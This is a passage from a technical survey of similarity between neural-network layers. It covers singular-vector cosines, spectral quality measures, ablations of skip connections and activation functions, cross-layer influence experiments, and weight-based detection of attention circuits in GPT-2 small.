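These cosines describe only one of the thousands of directions in each matrix. *Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) compares all the directions, but between the two MLP matrices inside each of GPT-2 Medium's 24 blocks. The first matrix writes to 4,096 neurons and the second reads from them. Everett wanted to predict the effective rank of an MLP's Jacobian from the spectra of its two matrices, which works only if their directions are unrelated. The calculation also accounts for how strongly each neuron responds to small changes in its input.

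Everett scaled the overlap so that unrelated directions give 1. The average over the 24 blocks was 0.96. The first two blocks were higher, at 1.6 and 1.3, and the others ranged from 0.78 to 1.02. But the top twenty directions in the ordering had an overlap of about 5, and the bottom twenty about 3.

An average near 1 can therefore include a small group of closely matched directions. Each block has 1,024 directions, so raising twenty of them from 1 to 5 increases the average by only 0.08. The average is misleading if those twenty carry most of the signal, as are the strong matches if the network mainly uses the other thousand. The overlap alone is not enough to determine which is the case.

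This measurement compares two matrices within one block, so it does not show whether different blocks are alike. Everett compared blocks by calculating the Jacobian of each block's MLP on a fixed prompt and taking the cosine between every pair of Jacobians. The cosine is high only if two blocks respond to the same directions and write to the same directions with the same sign. It averaged 0.15 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.18 in GPT-2 Small, compared with about 0.001 at random initialisation. The blocks therefore partly reinforce one another, at least on that prompt, but most of what each block does is different.

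Llama's layers could differ in the same way despite their high cosines. Suppose the leading direction of a query matrix holds 5% of its squared singular values and has a cosine of 0.82 with its neighbour's, while the other directions have cosines of about 0.012, the level expected by chance. The weighted score is then 0.05 × 0.82 + 0.95 × 0.012, or about 0.05. Two such layers have similar leading directions but little else in common, which matters to anyone hoping to merge them.

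### Common directions and outlier dimensions

Layers might look alike because they all read the same constant component, present in the residual stream for every token. Reading it has the same effect as adding a constant to each neuron or query. The weights would then have real same-side similarity, but the shared direction would carry no information about the particular input.

Two features of Llama's results suggest that such a direction exists. The first is the difference between the results for whole matrices and those for single heads. A query matrix in Llama-3.1-8B stacks 32 heads. If all of them read one common direction with strength 1, the whole matrix has a singular value of √32, or about 5.7, for that direction. This can make it the matrix's leading direction even if each head also reads a different direction of its own with strength 3. Whole-matrix comparisons therefore give more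 weight to directions that many heads share.

The second is the cosine of 0.57 between the write directions of neighbouring Gate matrices. Each direction has one entry per neuron, and the numbering of neurons is unrelated between layers, so the cosine should be near zero unless the directions push most neurons the same way, in which case renumbering hardly changes them. A cosine of 0.57 would require a little over half of each direction's squared length to lie along the direction that weights all neurons equally. The leading direction that Gate reads therefore probably raises or lowers most of a layer's neurons together.

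Min and Wang's scores for trained language models fall as layers get farther apart, so a single fixed direction can't fully explain them. Such a direction would make distant layers as similar as neighbours, as Everett shows in untrained networks whose blocks have one weight matrix and a ReLU. ReLU outputs are never negative, so the average output of every block contains the same positive component. The cosine between the average outputs of any two blocks was about 0.32, however far apart they were. Adding a second matrix to each block reduced it to zero.

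Jeong and colleagues also found evidence against a fixed direction. Before plotting the leading vectors of Llama's 32 layers, they subtracted the average vector, which removes any component that is the same in every layer. Three dimensions still captured 55% of the remaining variation for queries and 53% for Gate, compared with about 10% for random vectors. The layers also followed a smooth path. However, a common direction that turns gradually with depth would produce the same result.

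Outlier dimensions, a few entries of the stream with unusually large values, could have a similar effect. If many matrices put much of their weight on the same entry, their leading directions will agree even if they treat all the other entries differently. One could test this by removing the largest entries, and separately the stream's average vector at each depth, and recalculating the cosines. Neither survey includes this test, so we don't know how much of the similarity would remain.

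### Spectrum shape and model quality

Other researchers use the shape of the spectrum to judge how well a network has been trained. Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney proposed the idea in papers published mainly between 2019 and 2021. They observed that the largest eigenvalues of WᵀW in trained networks roughly follow a power law, in which the density of eigenvalues of size u is proportional to u^(−α). Doubling u makes eigenvalues 4 times rarer if α is 2 and 64 times rarer if α is 6, so a small α means a "heavy tail" of large eigenvalues. *SETOL* (2025), a later version of the theory, associates a smaller α with better models when α is between 2 and 6.

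Like effective rank, α ignores directions, and it is also hard to estimate. *Early-stopping for Transformer model training* (2025) notes that statistical tests cannot reliably distinguish a power law from a log-normal distribution unless the dataset is exceptionally large, and a weight matrix has at most a few thousand singular values.

Wilson, Hodgkinson, Mahoney and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, defend the general approach with a new measure. They derive it from Bayesian statistics and calculate it from the final layer's weights alone, with lower values indicating a better model. When its one adjustable constant is set to minimise it, the measure depends only on the ratio of the arithmetic mean of the squared singular values to their geometric mean. This ratio is 1 for a flat spectrum and about 6.9 for one singular value of 10 and nine of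 1. A flat spectrum therefore scores best in this form, so the measure does not simply reward heavier tails. Wilson and colleagues also derive an optimal degree of heaviness, which they link to underfitting and overfitting in image models.

They report that the measure correlates strongly with accuracy among image models, Pythia language models and Qwen3.5 language models. Some of these comparisons include models of different widths, which their derivation does not directly justify. Larger models in a family also tend to be more accurate, so model size may explain part of the correlation. They also find that the measure follows test error while a single model trains, which model size cannot explain.

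Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026) reach the opposite conclusion about α in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*. They trained 100 small networks to classify handwritten digits, with an average accuracy of 96.8%, and each layer's average α was between 3.8 and 4.8. They then reset one layer at a time to its starting weights or gave it new random ones. Many networks remained accurate after a middle layer was reset to its starting weights, although its α moved far outside the supposedly good range. Other networks lost most of their accuracy after a layer received new random weights, yet that layer's α stayed around 5. They report similar failures in larger models, including GPT-2 and Pythia-1B.

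The first result is weaker evidence against α than it seems. A layer with its starting weights is untrained, so a poor α describes it correctly. The experiment shows that the network did not need that layer's training. The second result is more damaging, because α was in the good range for a layer that had ruined the network. A small share of 10,000 untrained layers also fell in that range by chance.

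*When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in language models that differ only in whether they use layer normalisation or replace it with a bounded function. At the largest of five model sizes, after training on 118 million tokens, α was below 6 in 92.2% of layers in the model with the bounded function, compared with 63.6% in the standard model. By this criterion the model with the bounded function was in better condition, but its loss on held-out text was 27.9% higher.

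## Experiments that change the architecture or push one layer

Surveys of trained models show that neighbouring layers resemble each other, but not why. To find the cause, researchers have to train networks that differ in only one respect, or disturb a network during training. Jeong and colleagues trained networks that differed in one respect to explain the similar read directions they had found in Llama. Lee altered one layer of a half-trained network and measured how the other layers changed as a result.

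### Removing skip connections and activation functions

Jeong and colleagues trained MLPs with 16 layers of 256 neurons to classify the handwritten digits of MNIST. Each layer computes

h_{l+1} = h_l + act(W_l h_l)

where h_l is the vector that enters layer l and act is the activation function. Adding h_l unchanged is called a skip connection or residual connection, and it gives the network a residual stream like a transformer's. They removed the skip connections, the activation function or both, and also tried other activation functions. The table shows averages over three random seeds. "Length-only" is an activation that keeps the direction of a vector and sets its length to 1, and tanh squeezes each entry into the range from −1 to 1.

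| Network | Test accuracy | Leading read directions | All read directions, weighted | Write-to-read alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip connections, ReLU | 97.6% | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Skip connections, tanh | 97.0% | 0.85 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Skip connections, length-only | 95.7% | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Skip connections, no activation | 90.9% | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| No skip connections, ReLU | 72.7% | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.59 |
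| Neither | 70.6% | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.31 |

With skip connections and ReLU, the cosine between neighbouring layers' leading read directions rose during training from 0.04, the chance level, to 0.96. Removing either the skip connections or the ReLU prevented most of this rise.

Even in the network with 0.96, the score is only 0.25 when all directions are weighted by their squared singular values. The second-strongest read directions have an average cosine of about 0.20. These layers therefore have one nearly identical read direction and otherwise differ.

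The last column shows that same-side similarity and write-to-read alignment can differ considerably in trained networks. In the ReLU network without skip connections, each layer receives only what the previous layer writes. Its write-to-read alignment is 0.59, although the leading read directions of neighbouring layers have a cosine of only 0.36. The tanh network has the opposite pattern, with very similar read directions but a write-to-read alignment of 0.15.

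### Why neighbouring layers receive similar updates

The first cause is that skip connections make the gradients of neighbouring layers similar. For each training example, the gradient of a weight matrix is a column vector multiplied by a row vector. The column is the error signal, which measures how the loss would change with each of the layer's outputs, and the row is the layer's input. The sum of these products over many examples is a matrix whose read directions are mixtures of the inputs and whose write directions are mixtures of the error signals.

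A skip connection keeps both parts similar from one layer to the next. The input of layer l+1 is the input of layer l plus a change. Going backward, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂h_l = ∂L/∂h_{l+1} · (I + ∂f_l/∂h_l)

where L is the loss and f_l is what layer l adds to the stream. The identity matrix I passes the error signal back unchanged, and the other term adds a correction. Jeong and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.95 between the leading read directions of neighbouring gradients at the first training step, before any weight had changed. Without skip connections, the ReLU network started at only 0.36 to 0.37.

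They emphasise the backward path in their explanation, but the inputs probably matter more for the read directions. At the end of training, the gradients in the ReLU network still agreed in their read directions, at 0.79, while their write directions agreed only at chance level. Shared error signals should have made the write directions similar too.

Similar gradients gradually produce similar weights because the final weights are the starting weights plus all the updates. The starting weights are random, so neighbouring layers begin with unrelated directions. Once the accumulated updates are larger than the starting weights along the strongest direction, the updates determine that direction.

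To test this, Jeong and colleagues changed a setting in the Adam optimizer to make the updates much smaller. The gradients of neighbouring layers still had a cosine of 0.95, but the cosine for their weights stayed at chance level, 0.05. The network still classified 96.8% of the test digits correctly. When they also made the starting weights much smaller, so that even small updates dominated, the cosine for the weights rose to 0.96 and the weighted score over all directions rose to 0.95, but accuracy fell to 88.5%.

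### How the directions drift apart

The second cause is whether the weights keep the similarity they acquire. Without an activation function, the gradients summed over training still had a cosine of 0.85, but the final weights had a cosine of only 0.26. Jeong and colleagues attribute this difference to the fact that the hidden coordinates of a linear network can be rotated freely.

Skip connections do not remove this freedom. Without an activation, layer l multiplies its input by T_l = I + W_l, so one can replace each T_l with

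M_l T_l M_{l−1}⁻¹

for any invertible matrices M_1 to M_15 (M_0 and M_16 are the identity). In the product of all 16 layers, each M meets its own inverse and cancels. The loss is therefore flat along 15 × 256², or 983,040, dimensions of a space with 1,048,576, which is 94% of them.

A gradient has no component along a direction in which the loss is flat, so plain gradient descent with infinitely small steps would not move along it. Adam can, because it rescales each entry of the gradient separately. Suppose there are two weights, the gradient is (3, 1), and the loss is flat along (1, −3), which is perpendicular to the gradient. Dividing each entry by its own size gives an update of (1, 1). The component along the flat direction is 45% of the update's length. The loss does not push the weights back, so these movements accumulate and can rotate each layer differently.

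Jeong and colleagues observed the process in a network without an activation function that started from very small weights. After one pass through the data, neighbouring layers had a cosine similarity of 0.99. By the fifteenth pass, the layers had rotated by 83° to 90° from their earlier directions and the similarity had fallen to about 0.19. Accuracy briefly dropped from 92% to 61% and then recovered to 92%, but the similarity did not recover. In a ReLU network with the same small starting weights, the layers rotated by only 15° to 31°, mostly together, and their similarity stayed at about 0.95.

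They then intervened in the drift by removing, at every step, the part of Adam's update that lay along the flat directions, which was between 38% and 86% of the update's length. This kept the cosine between 0.83 and 0.93 over the period when it otherwise collapsed to 0.16. Removing 70% of that part delayed the collapse by 12 passes. When they removed all of it until pass 25 and then stopped, the cosine collapsed by pass 43. These results are good evidence that drift causes the loss of similarity in the linear network, although each condition had only one run. Even with the correction on throughout, the cosine slowly declined to 0.53, for reasons they did not identify.

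An element-wise activation such as ReLU removes the freedom to rotate the coordinates between two layers. For example, applying ReLU to (1, −1) gives (1, 0), and a quarter turn anticlockwise then gives (0, 1). Turning first gives (1, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Because the order matters, such a rotation changes what the network computes and usually raises the loss.

### Does the activation have to break the rotation symmetry?

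A function is rotation-equivariant if rotating its input has the same effect as rotating its output. Jeong and colleagues measured how far each activation departs from this and compared that departure with the similarity of the weights. Across 12 networks with skip connections, the two had a rank correlation of 0.89. Several of the networks used leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a fixed slope instead of setting them to zero. The leading read directions had a cosine of 0.19 when the slope was 0.7, which is fairly close to a linear function, and 0.91 when it was 0.1, which is close to ReLU.

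Breaking equivariance did not by itself produce a high cosine. Replacing the activation with a linear map that scaled each coordinate by a fixed amount gave a cosine of only 0.16, and replacing it with one that reordered the coordinates gave only 0.14. In both cases the layers still combined linearly, so the flat directions remained.

The length-only activation was meant to test the reverse case, a function that is nonlinear but rotation-equivariant. It gave a cosine of 0.44, less than half of ReLU's, and Jeong and colleagues conclude that breaking the rotational symmetry, not nonlinearity alone, is the "active ingredient". An earlier version of the paper used a different function for this control, which turned out to be almost exactly the identity at the scale of the network's activations.

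This control is weaker evidence for the drift explanation than it first appears. In the length-only network, the gradients summed over training had a cosine of only 0.48, so the weights kept nearly all of the similarity in their updates, and their low score came from less similar gradients. This agrees with Jeong and colleagues' own argument that any nonlinear function combined with a skip connection prevents neighbouring layers from rotating independently. The length-only network also has a higher weighted score than the ReLU network, 0.31 against 0.25, so which of the two has more similar layers depends on whether the comparison uses only the leading direction or all directions.

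Layer normalisation also spreads similarity over more directions. A network with skip connections and normalisation but no activation function had a cosine of 0.67 for the leading directions and a weighted score of 0.32. Adding ReLU raised the cosine to 0.89 and lowered the weighted score to 0.25.

### Similarity without better performance

Networks whose read directions differed greatly in similarity reached about the same accuracy, which suggests that similar read directions are not a sign that layers work well together. The leaky ReLU network with a slope of 0.7 reached 96.5% with a cosine of 0.19, and the one with a slope of 0.1 reached 97.0% with a cosine of 0.91. On CIFAR-10, which is much harder for these MLPs, a tanh network (cosine 0.80) and a leaky ReLU network with a slope of 0.7 (cosine 0.14) both reached about 48%.

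The task also made little difference. Jeong and colleagues trained three of the architectures on six image datasets. On every dataset, the cosine was above 0.92 for the network with skip connections and ReLU, below 0.27 for the one without an activation, and between 0.38 and 0.48 for the one without skip connections. The effective rank of the gradients, calculated from squared singular values, ranged from 1.6 to 15.4 in the network with skip connections and ReLU and was only weakly related to similarity. A high cosine in these networks therefore mainly reflects the architecture, and comparing the cosines of two models with different activation functions would reveal little about what either has learned.

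In the trained linear network, rotating the hidden coordinates and compensating in the neighbouring layers reduced the cosine from 0.17 to 0.05 and left accuracy at 91.5%. Such compensation is not possible with ReLU. When Jeong and colleagues applied independent random rotations to both sides of every weight matrix in the trained ReLU network, the cosine fell from 0.96 to 0.05 and accuracy fell from 97.6% to 10%, the level of guessing. The rotations did not change the singular values, so every layer kept the same effective rank.

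This does not show that the network needed similar layers, because random rotations disrupt everything that depends on particular neurons, including any computation in which neighbouring layers differ. A test of similarity itself would have to remove it while preserving the rest of what each layer does, and Jeong and colleagues found no rotation that did this.

Their data also suggest that ReLU sets nearly all of its input to zero in at least some layers, which might be an effect of the common direction. For ReLU, their measure of departure from equivariance equals the average squared size of the activation's inputs divided by twice that of its outputs. This would be 1 if the inputs were positive and negative equally often, but it averages 193 over the layers. So in at least some layers, the outputs have less than 0.3% of the squared size of the inputs.

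As in Llama, the common direction may be a component of the stream that hardly varies with the input. These layers have no bias terms, the constants that normally set how easily each neuron turns on, so such a component could act as a substitute that pushes most of their neurons below zero. Jeong and colleagues did not test this, but adding biases or subtracting the average input before training could.

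MNIST also requires much less depth than these networks have. A plain two-layer MLP reached 99.2% accuracy, higher than any of the 16-layer networks, so many of the 16 layers may have contributed little of their own. Depth did not cause the similarity, however, because a four-layer version already had a cosine of 0.82.

### The same ablations in small transformers

Jeong and colleagues repeated the activation test with an eight-layer Llama-style transformer that has a width of 256 and about 34 million parameters. They trained it on Wikipedia text for 10,000 steps. Its MLPs apply the activation function (SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU) to the output of the Gate matrix, then multiply the result, entry by entry, by the output of the Up matrix.

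The table gives the cosine between neighbours on the side that touches the residual stream. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Activation | Perplexity | Query | Key | Value | Gate | Up | Output | Down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU | 41.9 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| GELU | 41.9 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.51 |
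| ReLU | 42.8 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| None | 43.2 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.52 |

Training the model without the activation lowered the Gate cosine from 0.66 to 0.37 but raised perplexity by only 3%. The model could therefore perform nearly as well with much less similarity between its Gate matrices, at least when it could adapt during training. Replacing SiLU with GELU raised the Gate cosine to 0.80 and left perplexity unchanged.

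The result is specific to Gate. The cosines of the query, key, value, Up and output matrices all rose without the activation, and the average over the seven matrices barely changed, from 0.40 to 0.41. Gate and Up have identical roles when there is no activation, because the network multiplies their outputs, and their cosines ended almost equal, at 0.37 and 0.36. The experiment supports the claim that the activation makes Gate different from Up, but it doesn't show that removing an activation makes a transformer's layers less alike overall.

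In a second intervention, Jeong and colleagues added a SiLU to the output of the value matrix, which normally has no nonlinear function of its own. Over three seeds, the cosine of its read directions rose from 0.20 to 0.33 and that of its write directions from 0.04 to 0.47, while perplexity stayed within the variation between seeds. This is direct evidence that a nonlinear function can make layers more similar without improving the model.

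The larger rise is on the side not connected to the residual stream. As with Llama's Gate matrices, a high cosine there probably comes from a direction that pushes most coordinates the same way, so the layers again seem more likely to share a threshold than a computation.

The transformers without skip connections or normalisation are less informative. The model without skip connections had cosines near chance, but its perplexity was 1,700, so it had hardly learned anything. The models without normalisation diverged. Apart from the value experiment, each transformer had only one seed, so a difference of 0.1 between two entries in the table could be random, though the drop in Gate is larger than that and agrees with the MLP results.

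*Common Origins, Divergent Destinations* (2026) gives separate evidence that architecture matters. It tracks six language models from four families during training and reports that the dominant directions of neighbouring MLPs align early, starting near the output and spreading towards the input. Pythia and BLOOM, which use GELU, kept this alignment in their weights, but OLMo-2 and TinyLlama, which use a gated MLP with SiLU, gradually lost it.

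This pattern does not fit easily with the high Gate cosine of 0.80 in the finished Llama-3.1-8B, which has the same kind of gated MLP. The two studies may be measuring different things, since the alignment of a whole MLP's transformation need not follow the leading read direction of one of its matrices. The model families also differ in training data, size and the presence of a gate, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the activation function as well as an experiment that changes only that function.

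### Pushing one layer during training

None of these experiments measures whether one layer affects another. Lee measured how layers affect each other's learning in the five-layer networks trained on addition modulo 113, with 512 trained using AdamW and 512 using SGLD. When the network computes an answer, layer 2 can affect layer 4 only through layer 3. During learning, every layer's update depends on the same output error, so a change in layer 2 can alter layer 4's next update even if layer 3 stays the same. There is therefore no obvious reason why neighbouring layers should influence each other's learning most.

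At many points in training, Lee copied the network and changed one layer of the copy over 32 steps, in the direction that raises its stable rank fastest. For a weight matrix W with stable rank r, this direction is

(2/σ₁²)(W − rσ₁u₁v₁ᵀ)

A push that raises the stable rank shrinks the largest singular value and increases the others. For example, a matrix with singular values 2 and 1 has a stable rank of 1.25. The derivatives of the stable rank with respect to these values are −0.25 and +0.5. Adding 0.4 times each derivative changes the singular values to 1.9 and 1.2 and raises the stable rank to 1.40. The AdamW pushes totalled 10% of the size of the layer's weights, and the SGLD pushes totalled an estimated 6 to 17%.

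Lee then trained the copy and the original under identical conditions and compared the stable ranks of their other layers. The response is the change in another layer's stable rank divided by the change in the pushed layer's. Each pair of layers has two responses, one for each direction of influence, which Lee combined by taking the square root of their product.

The main test is whether the average response is largest for neighbouring layers, smaller for layers two apart and smallest for layers three apart. It excludes layer 1 because that layer's input comes directly from the data. The table gives the share of networks with this order.

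| Optimiser and delay after the push began | Pushes up to step 15,000 | Pushes from step 60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW, 1 step | 23.2% | 97.5% |
| AdamW, 511 steps | 30.3% | 99.6% |
| SGLD, 1 step | 39.3% | 82.4% |
| SGLD, 511 steps | 26.1% | 92.1% |

If all six orders were equally likely, about 17% of networks would have this one. The order therefore develops during training and is not built into the architecture. The SGLD result at 511 steps is less certain because those networks sometimes lose most of their accuracy for a few hundred steps. Lee discarded comparisons affected by these drops, which left 165 of the 512 networks with enough data.

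The layers developed a low stable rank much earlier. In the AdamW networks, the average over layers 2 to 5 was about 6 or 7 by step 4,000, down from 256 in most of these layers at the start. The order by distance did not become stable until around step 20,000. We therefore could not have told, just from each layer having only a few strong directions, whether the layers had begun to influence each other in this way.

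### How much depends on distance

The order of the averages can hide large differences between pairs. The following responses come from late pushes, 511 steps after they began.

| Layers | Distance | AdamW | SGLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 6.93% | 1.14% |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 6.93% | 2.30% |
| 4 and 5 | 1 | 3.10% | 1.08% |
| 2 and 4 | 2 | 6.42% | 1.24% |
| 3 and 5 | 2 | 2.89% | 0.87% |
| 2 and 5 | 3 | 2.65% | 0.50% |

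In the AdamW networks, layers 2 and 4 respond to each other twice as strongly as neighbouring layers 4 and 5 do. Layer 5 responds weakly to every layer, and it is in one of the three neighbouring pairs, one of the two pairs at distance two, and the only pair at distance three. Much of the decline in the average response at greater distances therefore comes from layer 5 rather than from distance.

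Lee corrected for this by assuming that each layer has an overall strength that multiplies all its responses. These strengths cancel in the ratio

√[(χ₂₄χ₃₅)/(χ₂₃χ₄₅)]

where χ₂₄ is the response between layers 2 and 4. A value below 1 means that layers two apart respond less than neighbours. Late in training, the ratio was below 1 in 99.4% of AdamW networks and 72.7% of SGLD networks, compared with 61.7% and 52.1% early on. Its median was 0.93 for AdamW and 0.94 for SGLD, so the preference for neighbours is small after the correction.

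The full order, with layers three apart also responding less than those two apart, remained in 74.8% of AdamW networks but only 33.9% of SGLD networks. For SGLD, the evidence supports a modestly stronger response in neighbouring layers but not a steady decline over longer distances. Lee notes that testing this properly would require deeper networks, which have several pairs at each distance.

### Why aligned layers respond to each other

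Pushing one layer can change another layer's gradient in two ways. It can change the errors in the network's answers, which every layer uses to update, and it can change how strongly the other layer affects those answers. Lee calculated both effects and found that the second was about 2% as large as the first with AdamW and 5 to 16% as large with SGLD. Layers therefore respond to each other mainly when changes to either would alter the answers in similar ways.

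Write-to-read alignment can produce this similarity. Suppose one layer writes most strongly to the direction that the next reads most strongly, with strengths of 3 and 4. A signal passing through both grows by a factor of 12. Weakening either layer by 10% reduces the factor to 10.8 for every input, as long as the neurons involved stay on. If we weaken the first layer, the output errors lead training to strengthen the signal again, and it can do so through the second layer. Lee's formula implies that the second layer's stable rank initially moves opposite to the first's, partly compensating for the push.

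These two layers can compensate for each other's strength, but neither can replace the other. The effect also depends on the strongest directions. Lee calculated how the answers would change if each layer were changed along a random direction or its tenth-strongest one. The changes in the answers were almost unrelated between layers, with cosines of at most 0.03, whereas pushes on the stable rank gave cosines between 0.77 and 0.99 in the AdamW networks.

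Across AdamW networks at step 20,000, the correlation between the alignment of neighbours and their response one step after the push was 0.80. It fell to 0.14 at step 40,000 and was slightly negative later. By then, alignment was close to 1 in nearly all the networks, so it could not explain why some responded more than others. In the SGLD networks, where alignment continued to vary, the correlation ranged from 0.36 to 0.62. For most pairs, the relation largely held after accounting for the layers' stable ranks, the size of their weights and the training loss.

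However, layers can respond without aligning. Layers 2 and 3 of the SGLD networks never aligned, yet their response of 1.14% after 511 steps was slightly larger than that of layers 4 and 5, which partly aligned. This may be partly because influence can pass through other layers over 511 steps, and because a push on layer 2 changes the answers about twice as much as one on layer 5. Lee did not change alignment directly. The correlations and the derivation make alignment a plausible cause of the response, but an experiment that rotated one layer's directions would provide stronger evidence.

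### Alignment in networks that only memorise

Fourteen of the AdamW networks learned every sum in their training data but never answered more than 3% of the other sums correctly. Alignment between their neighbouring layers was 0.98, compared with 0.96 in the other 498 networks. After late pushes, 11 of the 14 had the full order by distance within one step, and all 14 had it at 511 steps. High alignment and strong mutual influence therefore do not mean that a network has found a general method.

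In Yunis and colleagues' image classifier, by contrast, the layers lost their alignment when the network had to memorise random labels. Weight decay may explain some of the difference, since Lee used a strong setting of 1.0 and kept training long after the networks had fitted their data, for 150,000 steps in total. Either way, one cannot use alignment to tell memorisation from generalisation without knowing how the network was trained.

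Lee's networks have no skip connections, attention or normalisation, and all were trained on the same examples of one arithmetic task. In the larger networks that Yunis studied, alignment was weak and later faded, so the mechanism Lee describes may have little alignment to act on there. Lee's paper is also a preprint from November 2026. Jeong and colleagues first published their paper in May 2026 and have not checked in large models whether layers drift apart during training. They caution against treating their cosines as fixed properties of an architecture. The cosine for the version without an activation function was 0.64 instead of 0.26 with a wider network and a different training schedule.

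## Tests against attention circuits already known

Researchers have traced a few circuits in language models by disabling attention heads or replacing their outputs and observing what changes in later heads. These circuits can test measures that use only weights. If experiments show that one head supplies information to another, a good measure of write-to-read alignment should rank that pair above most others.

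Two circuits are the standard tests. In the induction circuit, a previous-token head records which token came before, and an induction head reads this record through its keys. The indirect-object-identification (IOI) circuit completes sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues traced it in GPT-2 small in 2022. Name-mover heads copy names to the output. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" occurs twice, and inhibition heads use this signal to change the name-mover heads' queries so that the name-mover heads attend less to "John". Researchers number heads by layer and position, starting from 0, so head 9.9 is the tenth head of the tenth layer.

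### From two-layer models to GPT-2 small

Elhage and colleagues tested the composition score on a two-layer transformer without MLPs and found high scores between previous-token heads and induction heads. Yamagiwa and colleagues repeated the test on a public model with two layers of eight heads. The projection kernel was large only between the strongest induction head and each of the two strongest previous-token heads. The composition score was high for just one of these two pairs and was relatively larger for many other pairs.

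The composition score worked less well in GPT-2 small, where Merullo and colleagues found that heads with experimentally confirmed links did not reliably score higher than random heads. They also cite Singh and colleagues, who found in 2024 that the score was very noisy in larger models.

The formula suggests a reason. Take a single component of the earlier head's matrix, σuvᵀ. Its composition score with a later matrix W′ is

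‖W′u‖ / ‖W′‖_F

The strength σ cancels, so a component's score depends only on how strongly the later head reads the direction u. The squared score of the whole head is the average of the squared component scores, weighted by each component's share of the squared singular values. The other 63 components therefore dilute the score of a link that uses only one. If one component scores 0.3, the others score 0.036 (the level expected by chance), and all have equal strength, the whole head scores only 0.052.

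### Single components that link heads

Merullo and colleagues avoided this dilution by scoring each of a head's 64 components separately. In inhibition head 8.6, component 2 (counting from 0) scored five standard deviations above the average for its link to name-mover head 9.9. If the component scores followed a normal distribution, the highest of 64 would typically be about 2.4 standard deviations above the average. The other inhibition heads, 7.3, 7.9 and 8.10, each had one dominant component too.

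| Link | Example | Input of the later head | Components that stand out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token to inhibition | 3.0 to 7.9 | Values | Two |
| Inhibition to name-mover | 8.6 to 9.9 | Queries | One |
| Previous-token to induction | 4.11 to 5.5 | Keys | None |

The linking components are often not the strongest in their heads. They include component 6 of head 7.9 and component 1 of head 8.10, so comparing only leading singular vectors would miss these links.

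The method failed on the induction link, although the original composition score had detected such links in two-layer models. One plausible explanation is that an induction link carries more information than an inhibition link. An inhibition head only needs to indicate which name to avoid, whereas a previous-token head has to convey which of tens of thousands of possible tokens came before. That may require many directions, none of which stands out.

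The method is also harder to apply to models that use RoPE, which rotates queries and keys by position, so a head has no single QK matrix to decompose. Merullo and colleagues suggest using the query and key matrices separately but did not test this.

### Testing whether the links matter

To test the components, Merullo and colleagues set one singular value of a head's OV matrix to zero, split the result back into output and value matrices, and ran the edited model on IOI sentences. They measured an inhibition score, which is name-mover 9.9's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first occurrence of the repeated name. The score is 1 if all the attention goes to the correct name and −1 if it all goes to that first occurrence.

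Removing the component with the highest composition score generally lowered the inhibition score by 7 to 14%, though editing head 7.3 had little effect. These reductions are modest, but each edit removed only one of 64 components from one of four inhibition heads.

A second experiment kept only one component in each inhibition head. The inhibition score fell from about 0.7 to 0.3 when that component was chosen by composition score, and to 0.04 when it was the component with the largest singular value. The composition score therefore identified the relevant direction much better than the singular value did.

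They also replaced a head's output with a vector along the linking direction and varied its length and sign. For component 1 of head 8.10, one sign made the name-mover avoid the first name and the other made it avoid the second, whichever name was correct, so the direction carries a name's position rather than the name itself. Random heads and other components did not have this effect.

Makelov and colleagues warned in 2024 that such interventions can mislead, because changing activity along a direction can alter the output through a route the model does not normally use. Merullo and colleagues therefore copied activity along the inhibition directions between sentences that differed minimally. This removed 97.5% of the model's preference for the correct name and switched its answer in 35% of cases. These directions, taken from the weights, had almost as much effect as one that Makelov and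 colleagues had optimised for the task, which achieved 111.5% and 45.1%. Makelov and colleagues' baseline had achieved −8% and 0%.

The same directions affect GPT-2 small's performance on another task, in which it reads a list of objects and then has to name the one missing from a second list. When Merullo and colleagues set the activity along three inhibition directions according to the position of the correct answer, accuracy with three objects rose from 64% to 86%. This shows that the later heads respond to this channel outside the IOI task, but not that the model could improve by itself, because the intervention used the correct answer.

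### How PR-AUC scores a ranking

Yamagiwa and colleagues compared measures on every pair of attention heads from different layers in GPT-2 small. They ranked the pairs three times, comparing the earlier head's output matrix first with the later head's query matrix, then with its key matrix, and then with its value matrix. They went down each ranking and checked whether the heads were on a list of 36 circuit heads. The list followed Kevin Wang and colleagues' circuit, with some changes based on how strongly heads attended to previous or repeated tokens in random sequences.

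Precision is the share of the heads found so far that are on the list, and recall is the share of the list found so far. PR-AUC is the area under the curve of precision against recall, which is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.25 in GPT-2 small, because 36 of its 144 heads are on the list.

The table gives the average over queries, keys and values. The chance levels follow from the number of heads listed for each model, which is 44 out of 384 for BLOOM-560M and 41 out of 336 for Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct. The simplified composition score uses only the output matrix of the earlier head and the query, key or value matrix of the later one, instead of the full OV and QK matrices.

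| Measure | GPT-2 small | BLOOM-560M | Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking, approximate | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Projection kernel | 0.395 | 0.268 | 0.251 |
| Composition score | 0.265 | 0.141 | 0.190 |
| Simplified composition score | 0.303 | 0.224 | 0.222 |
| Linear CKA | 0.356 | 0.155 | 0.092 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.342 | 0.147 | 0.091 |

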